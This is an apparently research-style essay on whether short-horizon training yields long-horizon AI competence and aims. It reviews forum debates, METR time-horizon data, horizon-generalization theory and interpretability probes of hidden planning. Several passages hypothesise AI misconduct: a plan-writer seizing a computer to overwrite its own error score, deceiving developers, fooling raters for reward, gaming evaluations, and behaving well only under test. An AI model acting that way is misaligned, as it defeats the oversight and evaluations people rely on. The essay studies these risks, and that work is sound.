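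### The system that writes plans

In 2022, Sam Marks raised a harder case in the comments on the essay. He proposed a system that writes plans for maximizing long-term profit and can also pursue various short-term goals. Edelman asked why this wouldn't count as a long-term goal, since long-term results determine whether a plan succeeds. *All of benedelman's Comments + Replies*, a page of Edelman's forum comments, contains much of the exchange.

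Marks's first reason was that writing a plan is a short task, and developers could train a system to do it at a human level by having it learn from people's predictions. This avoids the fading signal that makes long training difficult. The second was that the system would have only short-term goals, such as producing the text of the plan, so it might fail in different ways. It might not plan ahead to take power from people, but it might still do so if it found that it already had enough power to succeed.

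Edelman replied that the reward would then depend on predicted consequences instead of actual ones, which made the system "an interesting middle ground", though still closer to a long-term agent. But Edelman couldn't see why the system would disempower people when it had the chance without having planned to in advance. If the predictor were good enough to foresee that more power would be useful, the system's earlier plans should already include gaining it.

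Marks answered with a simpler system that only imitates human-written plans labeled by quality. Suppose training goes slightly wrong and gives the system the goal of a low number in the memory location that stores its current prediction error. Usually the best way to achieve this is to write a good plan. Manipulating people into lowering the number next month wouldn't help, because the goal covers only the current episode. But if the system's ordinary work has given it enough access to take over the computer before the episode ends, it may do so and set the number itself.

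This answer is consistent, but it works by changing the reward. Suppose asking for administrator access would cost the contractor 1 point of pay this week and bring in an extra 5 in week 4. A learner whose reward is forecast income immediately gets a net 4 points for asking, so it has a reason to seek access from the start. An imitator is rewarded for asking only if the human planners would have asked. Edelman's objection therefore holds for a system rewarded with profit forecasts, and Marks's answer holds for one rewarded for resembling human plans. The quality labels could make the two systems more alike if the people who assign them base them on predicted profit.

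Even in Marks's version, the plan and the planner can be dangerous in different ways. A plan for maximum profit might involve giving the system more control, regardless of the system's own goals. People who follow such plans could give the system access it never tried to get.

In Carlsmith's more hopeful version, someone wants to make a billion dollars within a year, legally and ethically, but doesn't know how. An AI suggests the next steps and cares only about the immediate reward for each suggestion. If the person can recognise good steps but not invent them, the AI's best strategy may be to suggest steps that really lead to the billion. Carlsmith accepts that the AI would then, in some sense, be aiming at a distant result, but says it would do so only for the short-term reward and so wouldn't have the usual reasons to seek power over the long term.

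The example assumes that the AI can't seize control of the reward and that the person can tell which steps are legal, ethical and likely to work. If the person is a poor judge, Carlsmith expects plans that look good but fail, rather than plans designed to help AI take over. But Carlsmith also warns that people may be unable to check the most important tasks or control which goals an AI ends up with, that others could easily turn such a system into a long-term optimiser, and that training one directly might work better.

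### Far-reaching work without a reason to deceive

Evan Hubinger argued more generally in *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (evhub, 2021) that a myopic optimiser could do long-term work without any incentive to deceive its developers. Its goal would concern only its next output, not what the output causes. Hubinger's example is a model that tries to match HCH, an imaginary arrangement in which a person answers questions with help from copies of themselves, who can consult further copies.

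To predict what HCH would recommend, the model might have to reason about results many years away, but only to get its present answer right. Deceiving the developers today to gain influence next year wouldn't bring today's answer closer to HCH's. The model would deceive them only if HCH would, so the developers need to choose something honest to imitate. This use of myopia differs from rewarding an agent with Q∗, because no one scores the answer by its predicted effects.

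Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that the task itself requires long-term reasoning. If a model designs a system of tiny machines that works for days, the design must reflect reasoning about those days, whatever the model's parts are like. Another commenter, johnswentworth, guessed that Yudkowsky would say the long-term reasoning had merely moved into HCH, and that replacing HCH with something both capable enough and safe would be about as hard as the whole alignment problem. Hubinger agreed that the model would have to understand long-term consequences, but denied that it would need to have any of them as a goal. Hubinger also thought that imitating HCH probably wouldn't be powerful enough for the most important tasks, and that developers would need other myopic objectives.

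The commenter TekhneMakre thought such a model would be very unnatural, because a system that understands distant consequences well enough to imitate good plans would, by default, come to pursue some of those consequences itself. Hubinger accepted that this could happen by default and said the hardest part would be finding a training process that avoids it. The argument therefore describes a kind of agent that would have no reason to deceive, but doesn't show that training on short-term rewards would produce one.

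Even a truly myopic agent could cause trouble if its objective depended on human approval. Hubinger discussed such an objective, under which a model trades on predictions of what a person will eventually conclude. Hubinger suspected that the model wouldn't deceive its developers to gain something later. But it might still win the person's approval in unsafe ways, which Hubinger considered less bad than deception but still a serious problem.

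## Whether skills learned on short tasks carry over to long ones

Builders can use forecasts, subgoals and rewards to get long-range behaviour from short-range training, but a system trained on short tasks may also handle longer ones without this help. Whether its competence extends to longer tasks is a separate question from whether its aims do. An agent could run a year-long project well while caring only about each day's results, or it could want a distant result but be too unreliable to achieve it. The evidence on competence is much better, because testers can score a finished task.

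### Reliability over many steps

In the simplest model of a long task, steps are independent, and an agent that succeeds at each step with probability p completes all n steps with probability pⁿ. An agent that succeeds at 99% of steps completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time, and raising its per-step success rate to 99.9% lets it complete a 1,000-step task about as often.

If an agent completes each step with probability p, independently of the others, and one failed step fails the whole task, it succeeds half the time on tasks of about 0.69/(1 − p) steps. That is 69 steps for an agent with p = 0.99 and 693 for one with p = 0.999. The two agents would be hard to tell apart on single steps, yet the second can take on tasks ten times as long. If the first agent has to succeed 80% of the time instead of half, it can manage only 22 steps.

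Agents can often notice and repair their mistakes. If an agent makes an error on 5% of steps and repairs a fraction c of those errors, the risk of a fatal error is 5% × (1 − c) per step.

| Errors repaired | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | almost 0 |
| 50% | 8% | almost 0 |
| 90% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 98% | 90% | 37% |

An agent that errs once in 20 steps and repairs 98% of its errors is therefore as reliable as one that errs once in 1,000 steps and repairs none. But repairs take extra time, and some mistakes can't be undone, such as deleting the only copy of the shop's orders. If a tenth of the first agent's errors are irreversible, it can complete at most 61% of 100-step tasks, even if it repairs all its other errors.

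The simple model can also be too optimistic. In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) chained school mathematics problems so that the answer to one supplied a number for the next. A small language model, Qwen-2.5-3B, solved 82.8% of single problems. If its errors were independent, it would have solved 68.5% of two-problem chains and 56.7% of three-problem chains, but it solved only 35.1% and 20.1%. They conclude that long chains require additional skills, such as keeping track of intermediate results, and they multiply p by a second factor that can fall as the chain grows.

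### METR's time horizons

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* provides the best-known measurements of the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it pays skilled professionals to do them and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time the task takes a human. The agent's *50% time horizon* is the human completion time at which its predicted chance of success is 50%.

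A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times come from people who are new to the project, so someone who already knew the code would probably need less time.

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these estimates:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
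|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

By the time of the last estimate, models were becoming too capable for the test to measure precisely. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that the test had few very long tasks and that many of the human completion times for those tasks were guesses. When METR added an early estimate for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

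*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new evaluations in November. METR's updated time horizon plot includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

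The growth rate of time horizons is better established than their length. Cotra puts it at a little under two doublings a year from 2019 to 2025, while Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months for the original plot. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a plausible systematic error in the human times could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

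The results also show the limits of the constant-risk model. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, which are close to GPT-5's 50% mark, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If random slips over many steps were the main cause of failure, it would have succeeded about half the time on each task. Many of the failures therefore seem to come from something the agent can't do.

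*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reports another departure from a steady risk of failure per step. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Beyond that range, difficulty rose with length again. Extending an AI's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

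### From test tasks to ordinary work

Mistakes are easier to recover from in METR's tasks than in many real ones. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences, which includes that few of the tasks punish mistakes, few require careful use of a limited resource, and none involve other agents. An agent that depends on repairing its errors will do better on such tasks than in a job where many mistakes are permanent. Witkin concludes that the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace many workers. That goes too far, since a rise from 30 seconds to many hours on the same kind of task is a large gain in competence. But these differences are a good reason not to treat a 12-hour horizon as the ability to do a day and a half of ordinary work.

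Evidence from real work supports the narrower criticism. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses OpenAI's and Google's data on how their staff use AI to argue that horizons on this work are far shorter than the benchmark figures. It also argues that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than in forecasts based on METR's chart.

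Some of the growth in time horizons may come from direct practice on long tasks, since developers such as Tencent and Alibaba have trained models on tasks lasting hours. The growth therefore also doesn't show that training on short tasks was enough. Separating the effect of direct practice from carryover from short tasks requires an experiment that controls the length of the training tasks.

### Training on short chains and testing on longer ones

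Motwani and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B by reinforcement learning on single problems, then on chains of two problems, and so on up to five, rewarding only a correct final answer. At several stages, they tested the model on chains longer than any it had been trained on.

| Chain tested | Before training | After training on chains up to one problem shorter | After training on chains of this length or longer |
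|---|---|---|---|
| 2 problems | 35.1% | 39.4% | 58.5% |
| 4 problems | 6.7% | 15.6% | 18.8% |
| 5 problems | 3.6% | 9.2% | 9.8% |

Training on single problems did little to improve the model's performance on chains of two. But training on chains of up to three problems produced most of the eventual gain on chains of four, and training on chains of up to four did the same for chains of five. The model apparently needed training on linking problems before that skill could carry over to longer chains.

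Training only on five-problem chains did not improve performance on long chains, because correct answers were too rare to learn from. Training on all five lengths mixed together, with the same amount of computing, did not help either. The gradual increase in length mattered because each stage made the next one learnable. The trained model also improved on harder mathematics tests, by up to a factor of 2.06. These results are good evidence for transfer over a small increase in length. However, the model was small, and even after all the training it solved fewer than one in ten of the longest chains.

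*Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) tests much larger increases in length. A *harness* is the software around a language model that lets it use tools or hand parts of a task to sub-agents. The researchers train models inside harnesses on texts of 32,000 to 64,000 tokens, for example, and test them on texts of 2 to 4 million tokens, up to 64 times as long. A harness could help because it can divide a long text into pieces of a size the model handled in training.

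A longer text doesn't necessarily make a task longer, though. METR doesn't count searching a ten-million-word document for a few facts as a long task, because many people could each search a part of it. A long task in METR's sense is more like repairing a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Dividing the material between sub-agents helps less with this kind of task, because each step depends on the results of the last.

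Builders who can get long tasks may prefer to train on them. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *Tev*, trained a 27-billion-parameter model on long computing and mathematics tasks, with rewards for partial progress. The model matched GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 on the benchmark it was trained for when each had five attempts per task. It also improved on terminal tasks from other benchmarks, including shorter ones, so skill can carry over from long tasks to shorter ones too. But this doesn't help a builder whose shortest realistic example takes a year.

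### Horizon generalization

Under some conditions, competence at short tasks guarantees competence at long ones. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Myers, Ji and Eysenbach, 2025) studies agents that must reach a given goal state, such as a position in a maze. In the paper's terms, a policy *generalizes over the horizon* if being optimal whenever the start and goal are close together makes it optimal for every start and goal, however far apart.

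Whether skills learned on short tasks carry over to long ones depends on a property called *planning invariance*. A policy is invariant to planning if it takes the same action when given a distant goal as when given a good waypoint on the way there, so a planner can't improve it by breaking the route into stages.

One way to get this property is to learn a distance d(s, g) from each state s to each goal g, and always take the action that brings the goal closest. The distance has to obey the triangle inequality

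d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g)

for every waypoint w, so a direct route is never longer than a detour. Unlike ordinary distance, it can differ in the two directions, since climbing out of a pit is harder than falling in. Mathematicians call this a *quasimetric*.

The proof starts from a policy that is optimal for every goal closer than some distance c. For a goal up to twice as far away, the best route has a waypoint within c. The policy takes the best action towards that waypoint, and planning invariance means it takes the same action towards the goal. It is therefore optimal up to 2c, and by the same argument up to 4c, 8c and so on.

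In practice, a policy's success rate falls when the distance doubles, and Myers and colleagues use η for the fraction that remains. They add up the success rate over all distances to get the policy's "reach", measured in units of the distance at which it always succeeds. If η stays constant, the reach in the worst case is 1 + η/(1 − 2η). This is 1.125 for η = 0.1 and becomes infinite once η reaches 0.5.

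An agent with infinite reach can still fail more often as the distance grows. With η = 0.8, its success rate falls to 51% at 8 times the original distance and 11% at 1,024 times. Under a constant risk per step, the success rate would fall much faster, because each doubling of the distance would square it.

On a simple navigation task, CMD-1, a method designed around the triangle inequality, had an η of about 0.8. Some methods that used straight-line distances between learned descriptions of states had an η of about 0.5. The researchers then trained simulated robots on goals within 10 metres and tested them on more distant goals. The table compares CMD-1 with CRL, which uses a standard network.

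| Distance doubled | Four-legged robot in a maze, CMD-1 | Same robot, CRL | Humanoid, CMD-1 | Humanoid, CRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 10 metres | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 to 30 metres | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| 25 to 50 metres | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.16 |

The quasimetric helped a lot in the maze, where the robot has to go around corners, and helped less with the humanoid. But η fell sharply with distance in every case, so the formula for infinite reach doesn't apply to these robots. Builders can't measure η on short tasks and assume it will stay the same on long ones.

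The theorem also assumes that the agent has mastered short trips everywhere. Planning invariance alone isn't enough, since a policy that acts at random is perfectly invariant to planning and still fails. The theorem doesn't cover places the agent has never seen, so it would apply to a ten-year task made up entirely of familiar weeks, but not to one that leads into unfamiliar kinds of situations.

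### When more short experience isn't enough

TD learning should in principle produce horizon generalization automatically, because it builds long-range values out of single steps. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this works when the agent gets enough data. It used recordings of up to a billion steps of simulated robots doing random things, such as moving blocks and pressing buttons, about 1,000 times the usual amount. It also removed difficulties such as interpreting camera images.

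None of four standard methods solved all four test tasks, and all of them failed completely at arranging eight blocks. They could solve versions with fewer objects, so the recordings contained the necessary skills. A network 35 times larger helped on some tasks but didn't fix the problem.

To find the cause, Park and colleagues built a task like a combination lock. The agent has to choose the right one of two actions in each of up to 4,096 states, and a wrong choice sends it back to the start. With one-step targets, each value estimate is learned from the estimate one step later, so errors can pass through thousands of estimates. With 64-step targets, the chain for 4,096 steps has only 64 links. Performance fell faster with one-step targets as the lock grew longer, and it tended to be worse when the learned values had larger errors. On the robot tasks, methods that shortened the chain of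 estimates, including SHARSA, made much better use of extra data.

*Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that shortening the horizon can remove the information needed to identify the best policy, however much data is available. For example, the contractor's two-week episodes leave out the later weeks, when the benefits of the overhaul appear. Someone building an agent therefore has to shorten the chain of forecasts while keeping the results that distinguish good plans from bad ones.

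### Long plans from short stretches of thought

These difficulties would matter less if few of the skills needed for long-range work could only be learned over a long time. In a forum discussion of long-term goals, one commenter argued that most planning is short-horizon thinking applied to long-horizon questions. A person can draw up a five-year plan in an afternoon, using the same habits of reasoning and revision they use to plan next week. The commenter was less sure about forming new concepts or understanding a field deeply, which may take longer horizons to learn.

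*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models that had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and GPT-5.5 had a 50% time horizon of about three minutes. METR's estimate for the older GPT-5, which could reason in writing and use tools, was about three hours. The comparison is rough because the two sets of tasks differ, but it suggests that current agents do long tasks largely by stringing together short stretches of thought and keeping written notes.

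A system can also learn about the long term without any long-term feedback. Language models are trained to predict the next token, and they learn a good deal about how careers, companies and wars unfold from what people have written. A commenter pointed out that even an agent with 15-minute episodes can benefit from learning about long-term processes, because the people around it act on long-term plans. It can predict their behavior better if it has learned, for example, that they work to support their families.

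### Do the agent's aims extend too?

Richard Ngo and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano debated this question in a forum discussion of one of Christiano's essays. Ngo expected developers to train reasoning skills on tasks with quick feedback and then rely on those skills for slower real-world tasks. He thought a system trained this way would understand the world well, and he saw little reason for it to pursue easily measured goals, such as fewer *reported* crimes instead of fewer crimes, over long periods.

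Christiano replied that a system could extend its behaviour from 100 days to 10,000 in several ways:

- It could gather money and other flexible resources now, then switch tomorrow to a plan for the remaining 9,999 days.
- It could apply a short-term predictor over more and more steps.
- It could deduce which actions are good over 10,000 days from the facts it already knows.
- It could repeat a step of abstraction. A system that has learned to group minutes into hours, hours into days and days into weeks might group months into years in the same way.

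Christiano expected training to favour methods that work on tasks of many lengths, because ways of thinking that work at only one length would drop out as developers lengthened the tasks from 3 seconds to 30 seconds to 5 minutes. But he thought many of the remaining methods would lead a system to pursue extended versions of its short-term goals. A system that learned to reduce reported crime over a week might go on reducing reported crime over decades, by whatever means worked.

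Ngo answered that long tasks differ in kind from short ones. Increasing someone's knowledge over ten minutes means telling them things, while over a year it might mean doing original research. Training a system on the short version of a task doesn't determine what it would aim for in the long version. Ngo thought a general motivation to follow instructions was much more likely to carry over, because developers can train it on a huge variety of examples. Prediction was a possible exception, since "making predictions" means much the same thing however far ahead the outcome is. This matters for an agent built around an outcome predictor, because its predictions need to extend to distant outcomes, while the builder can specify separately how the evaluator scores those outcomes.

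Christiano thought that following instructions was ambiguous, because a system might learn to do either what the person meant or whatever the person would rate highly. Whenever the system can fool the person, aiming for high ratings earns more reward. Ngo replied that a system receives instructions throughout its training but may not have the concept of a reward for much of it, so human intentions are more natural for it to learn. Ngo accepted that opportunities to fool people weakened this argument, but expected systems to be bad at this during most of their training.

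Christiano also questioned whether useful short tasks differ much from long ones. Maximizing wealth over 100 minutes is very different from maximizing it over a year, but the 100-minute task is almost useless, except in fields like day trading, where market prices act as a value function. Useful short tasks already involve preparing for the future and gaining influence, so Christiano expected training on them to teach habits that carry over to longer tasks.

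### Feedback for training and feedback for deployment

Part of the disagreement was about two uses of feedback. Developers need cheap feedback for training because they use it so many times. They can spend much more on feedback for deciding whether to deploy or withdraw the finished system. Another participant suggested that this second kind could cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much per judgement. It can also cover longer periods, such as a year of use.

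Ngo thought this gap offered some protection, because a system that is never trained on the slow, careful evaluations won't have learned to game them. Developers could still select for gaming by trying several systems and keeping the ones that look best after a year, but Ngo thought this selection would be weak because each trial takes so long.

Christiano expected a smaller gap. Developers choose training feedback so that their systems will do well in later evaluations, and collecting 10,000 historical examples of one-year plans seemed realistic. If training already covers tasks from one second to one month long, a range of more than a millionfold, extending it to two years adds only a factor of 24. Developers could also train a model to predict the results of slow evaluations and use its forecasts for training or planning, since predicting a careful judgement is often much easier than producing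 behaviour that would be judged favourably.

That last suggestion amounts to rewarding a short-horizon learner for predicted long-term results, which weakens Ngo's protection. Once developers use the forecasts as rewards, they train the system to do whatever is predicted to score well on the slow evaluations, including anything that would make the results misleading. Developers who want an independent check would have to keep some evaluations out of both the system's training and the predictor's.

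Neither of them had experiments that could settle which aims carry over, and the measurements of competence don't settle it either. The commenter who described planning as short-horizon thinking also warned against treating weak long-range skills as a safeguard. Training on short tasks makes it harder to learn complex skills whose benefits appear only after a long time. But pursuing a distant goal in simple ways takes much less skill, and the commenter expected that developers could quickly fine-tune a capable system to do it, or that the system might start doing it without being asked.

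## Testing whether an agent steers by distant results

Nobody has settled whether an agent's aims extend as far as its skills, but an assessor can still test a particular system. This is hard because agents can make the same choice for different reasons. One contractor might overhaul the ordering system because it predicts more pay in weeks 2 to 4, while another might do so because it learned to copy engineers who usually overhaul faulty systems. Only the first is a long-horizon agent. To tell them apart, the assessor can inspect the agent's design, test its behaviour and look for predictions inside its network.

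### Inspecting the design

The assessor starts by looking for an explicit predictor, such as a world model or a value function, and then asks:

- How far ahead do the predictions reach?
- What does the chooser maximise, and over what period?
- If the developers trained the system with rewards, how did they calculate them?

The answers can differ from what the system's description suggests. A contractor that searches only two weeks ahead, or trains in one-week episodes, may still choose actions based on their effects over all four weeks if a value function or a forecast-based reward accounts for the remaining weeks.

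If the predictor and the evaluator both cover the full four weeks, the builders meant the system to be a long-horizon agent. It may still not behave like one, for example if its value function never learned what happens after an overhaul. The lack of an explicit predictor is even weaker evidence that a system is not a long-horizon agent, because a network can learn to plan without a built-in planner.

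### Three tests of behaviour

The simplest test is whether the agent gives up an early reward for a larger one later. The contractor passes if it chooses the overhaul, which earns nothing in week 1. But the contractor that copies engineers also passes, so passing doesn't prove that an agent steers by distant results. Failing is also ambiguous, because an agent that cares about all four weeks might choose the quick fix if it wrongly expects the overhaul to go badly.

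A better test changes only the distant result. Suppose the client announces that it will scrap the ordering system after two weeks. The pay for weeks 1 and 2 stays the same, but the quick fix now earns 5 in total and the overhaul earns 4. A contractor that steers by total pay should switch to the quick fix, while one that overhauls out of habit will still choose the overhaul.

The assessor can also vary how long the system will stay in use. For n weeks, the overhaul is worth more when

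3(γ + γ² + … + γ^(n−1)) > 4

A contractor that counts every week equally (γ = 1) switches to the overhaul at three weeks. One with γ = 0.6 switches at six, and one with γ below 4/7 never does. The switching point therefore roughly measures how much weight the agent gives to later weeks, as long as its forecasts are accurate. The assessor should announce the change in several ways and include irrelevant announcements as controls, because the agent may have learned to associate a word like "scrap" with quick fixes.

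The third test blocks the agent's usual route to the result. If the client forbids any shutdown, a contractor aiming for a reliable system in week 4 might build a replacement alongside the old one and move the orders across at night, while one following a habit might keep asking for a shutdown. Finding a new route is good evidence of steering by results, particularly if nothing similar appeared in training, but failing to find one may only show a lack of skill.

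In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) show why such tests need controls. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model, move through small grids towards a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. They then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. An assessor who had seen only the version with the door might have concluded that the model fetched the key purely to open it.

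The model's moves also became less accurate in larger and more crowded grids, even though its instructions stayed the same. A drop in performance can therefore come from limited ability rather than a weaker tendency to pursue the goal. Arghal and colleagues also warn that a system with different goals might behave well in a test because doing so serves those goals.

### Working out an agent's predictions from its choices

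The switching-point method has a more general form. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and shows how to extract that model by giving the agent different goals and watching what it does.

The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and the probabilities of moving between states never change. The agent sees the full state and doesn't choose its actions at random. It can pursue sequences of up to n subgoals, where n is the *goal depth*. Its chance of achieving each goal is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, so δ is its maximum failure rate relative to a perfect agent.

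Suppose an assessor wants to know how likely the agent thinks a patch is to hold for a week. The assessor gives it a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- It presses a green button, then patches the system 50 times, and at most k of the patches hold.
- It presses a red button, then patches the system 50 times, and more than k of the patches hold.

The agent must commit to one of these with its first action. If patches hold 70% of the time, about 35 of the 50 should hold. A competent agent presses red when k is 20, because more than 20 patches will almost certainly hold, and green when k is 45. The assessor raises k until the agent switches from red to green. If it switches at 35, its behaviour reflects a probability of about 35/50, or 70%. Repeating this for every state, action and next state produces a complete one-step world model.

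For a true probability p, the error in the extracted estimate is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Each try adds two subgoals, one for making the attempt and one for its result. Pressing the button adds one more, so fifty tries need a goal depth of 101. The table gives the largest possible error for p = 0.7.

| Goal depth | Tries | Failure rate 10% | Failure rate 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 5 | 0.22 | 0.65 |
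| 101 | 50 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| 1,001 | 500 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

Deeper goals make the estimate more accurate because similar probabilities are easier to tell apart over many tries. Even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if its failure rate stays the same on very deep goals. Its model may still be poor for rare events, whose probabilities can be small compared with the error.

Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can recover even rough probabilities from the choices of an agent that pursues only immediate results. Such an agent has to know which action is most likely to work in the next step, but not how likely any action is to work. It would make the same choice whether the best action worked 60% of the time or 90%. This limit depends on the goals the agent can achieve, not on how it was trained. Probabilities could be recovered from the choices of a learner trained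 only on immediate rewards if those rewards were forecasts that taught it to achieve many kinds of multi-step goals.

Richens and colleagues tested the extraction in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions, but the average error still fell with depth at about the predicted rate. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to environments they can only partly observe. It also shows that the agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals than the original theorem requires.

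The result weakens any assurance based on calling an agent "model-free". But it doesn't apply to a contractor that can pursue only one fixed objective, however far-sighted. It also proves only that the agent's policy contains the information. Richens and colleagues say it doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan.

### Finding plans in networks that nobody built to plan

To find out whether an agent uses its predictions, an assessor has to examine its *activations*, the numbers its network computes while it runs. The assessor can train a *probe*, a small classifier, to detect a particular fact from the activations, such as where the agent will move later. Probes can detect information that the network never uses, so the assessor also has to change the activations and see whether the agent's actions change as expected.

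Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, did both with an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle where the player pushes boxes onto targets. Pushing a box into the wrong corner can make the puzzle unsolvable, so thinking ahead matters. The agent learned by model-free reinforcement learning, and its network has no explicit world model.

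The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The probes were far more accurate when given the network's activations than when given the board itself. Together, their predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the agent sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one. The planned routes became more accurate when the agent had to wait five steps before moving.

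They then tried to change the agent's plan. In levels with a short route and a long one, they altered the activations to mark the short route as unused and the start of the long one as the way to go. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by taking the long route.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own route, using the probes' directions | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
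| Agent's own route, using random directions | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Route for a box, using the probes' directions | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Route for a box, using random directions | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

This is strong evidence that the plans guide the agent's actions. The agent also began to benefit from extra thinking time at about the same point in training as its plans became readable. However, the main results come from one agent with an unusual network that does several rounds of computation before each move.

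One source of evidence is Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that people use. It normally combines a neural network with tree search, but *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied how the network chooses moves without the search. The study used 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker one didn't. A probe was 92% accurate at reading which move the network would make after its opponent's reply, compared with 15% for an untrained copy.

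They also used *activation patching*, which copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another. They ran the network on a slightly altered position and copied the activations for a single square into the run on the original position. When the later move would land on that square, the odds of the right first move fell by enough to reduce a 50% probability to 13%. Patching most other squares had much less effect. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) extends the finding to the seventh move of a sequence, counting both players' moves, though the probe was much less accurate at that distance.

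A network can also work out a good plan and not follow it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reports 8,648 puzzles in which Leela's middle layers favoured the right move but the network's final output was a different move. The look-ahead still worked in these positions. In 97% of them, the network's own value estimate was higher after the right move than after the move it chose. The later layers had shifted towards safer play. When the researchers pushed the activations back the other way, the network found the right move in 71.7% of the puzzles. An assessor who finds a plan inside an agent still has to check that the agent acts on it.

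### Hidden planning in language models

Researchers have found less evidence of hidden planning in language models, and it mostly concerns the next few words. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) counts a model as planning only if its internal representation of a later word causes it to write that word and shapes the words leading up to it.

In the simplest test, the model completes "Someone who handles financial records is" and has to write "an" because "accountant" comes next. Of the Qwen-3 models tested this way, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, got "an" right more than 80% of the time. Suppressing the features that represented the planned word made correct answers less likely, and strengthening those features helped smaller models that had failed.

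The same models did little planning when they completed rhyming couplets. In the larger models, changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line gave the second line the new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the earlier words in the second line didn't make that rhyme easier to reach. Hanna and Ameisen contrast this with an earlier finding by Lindsey and colleagues that Claude 3.5 Haiku chose "rabbit" as a rhyme in advance and built the line around it. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning may encourage more planning than ordinary text training, because the model then has to continue from its own earlier outputs.

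Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, show that a probe alone can be misleading. They tested models from three families and could read the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest model of each. They then patched in activations from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this produced the new rhyme up to 63% of the time. It had almost no effect in the other models, because their rhymes still depended on the last word of the first line. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) likewise counts a readable future word as planning only if changing its representation changes what the model writes.

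The agent's action also has to change in the expected way. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), skipping part of one layer changed the agent's action in up to 29.2% of cases. The skip wasn't intended to produce any particular action, so this result shows only that damaging the network disrupts its choices. If an assessor alters the contractor's forecast for week 4, the relevant measure is how often the contractor switches to the option the new forecast favours.

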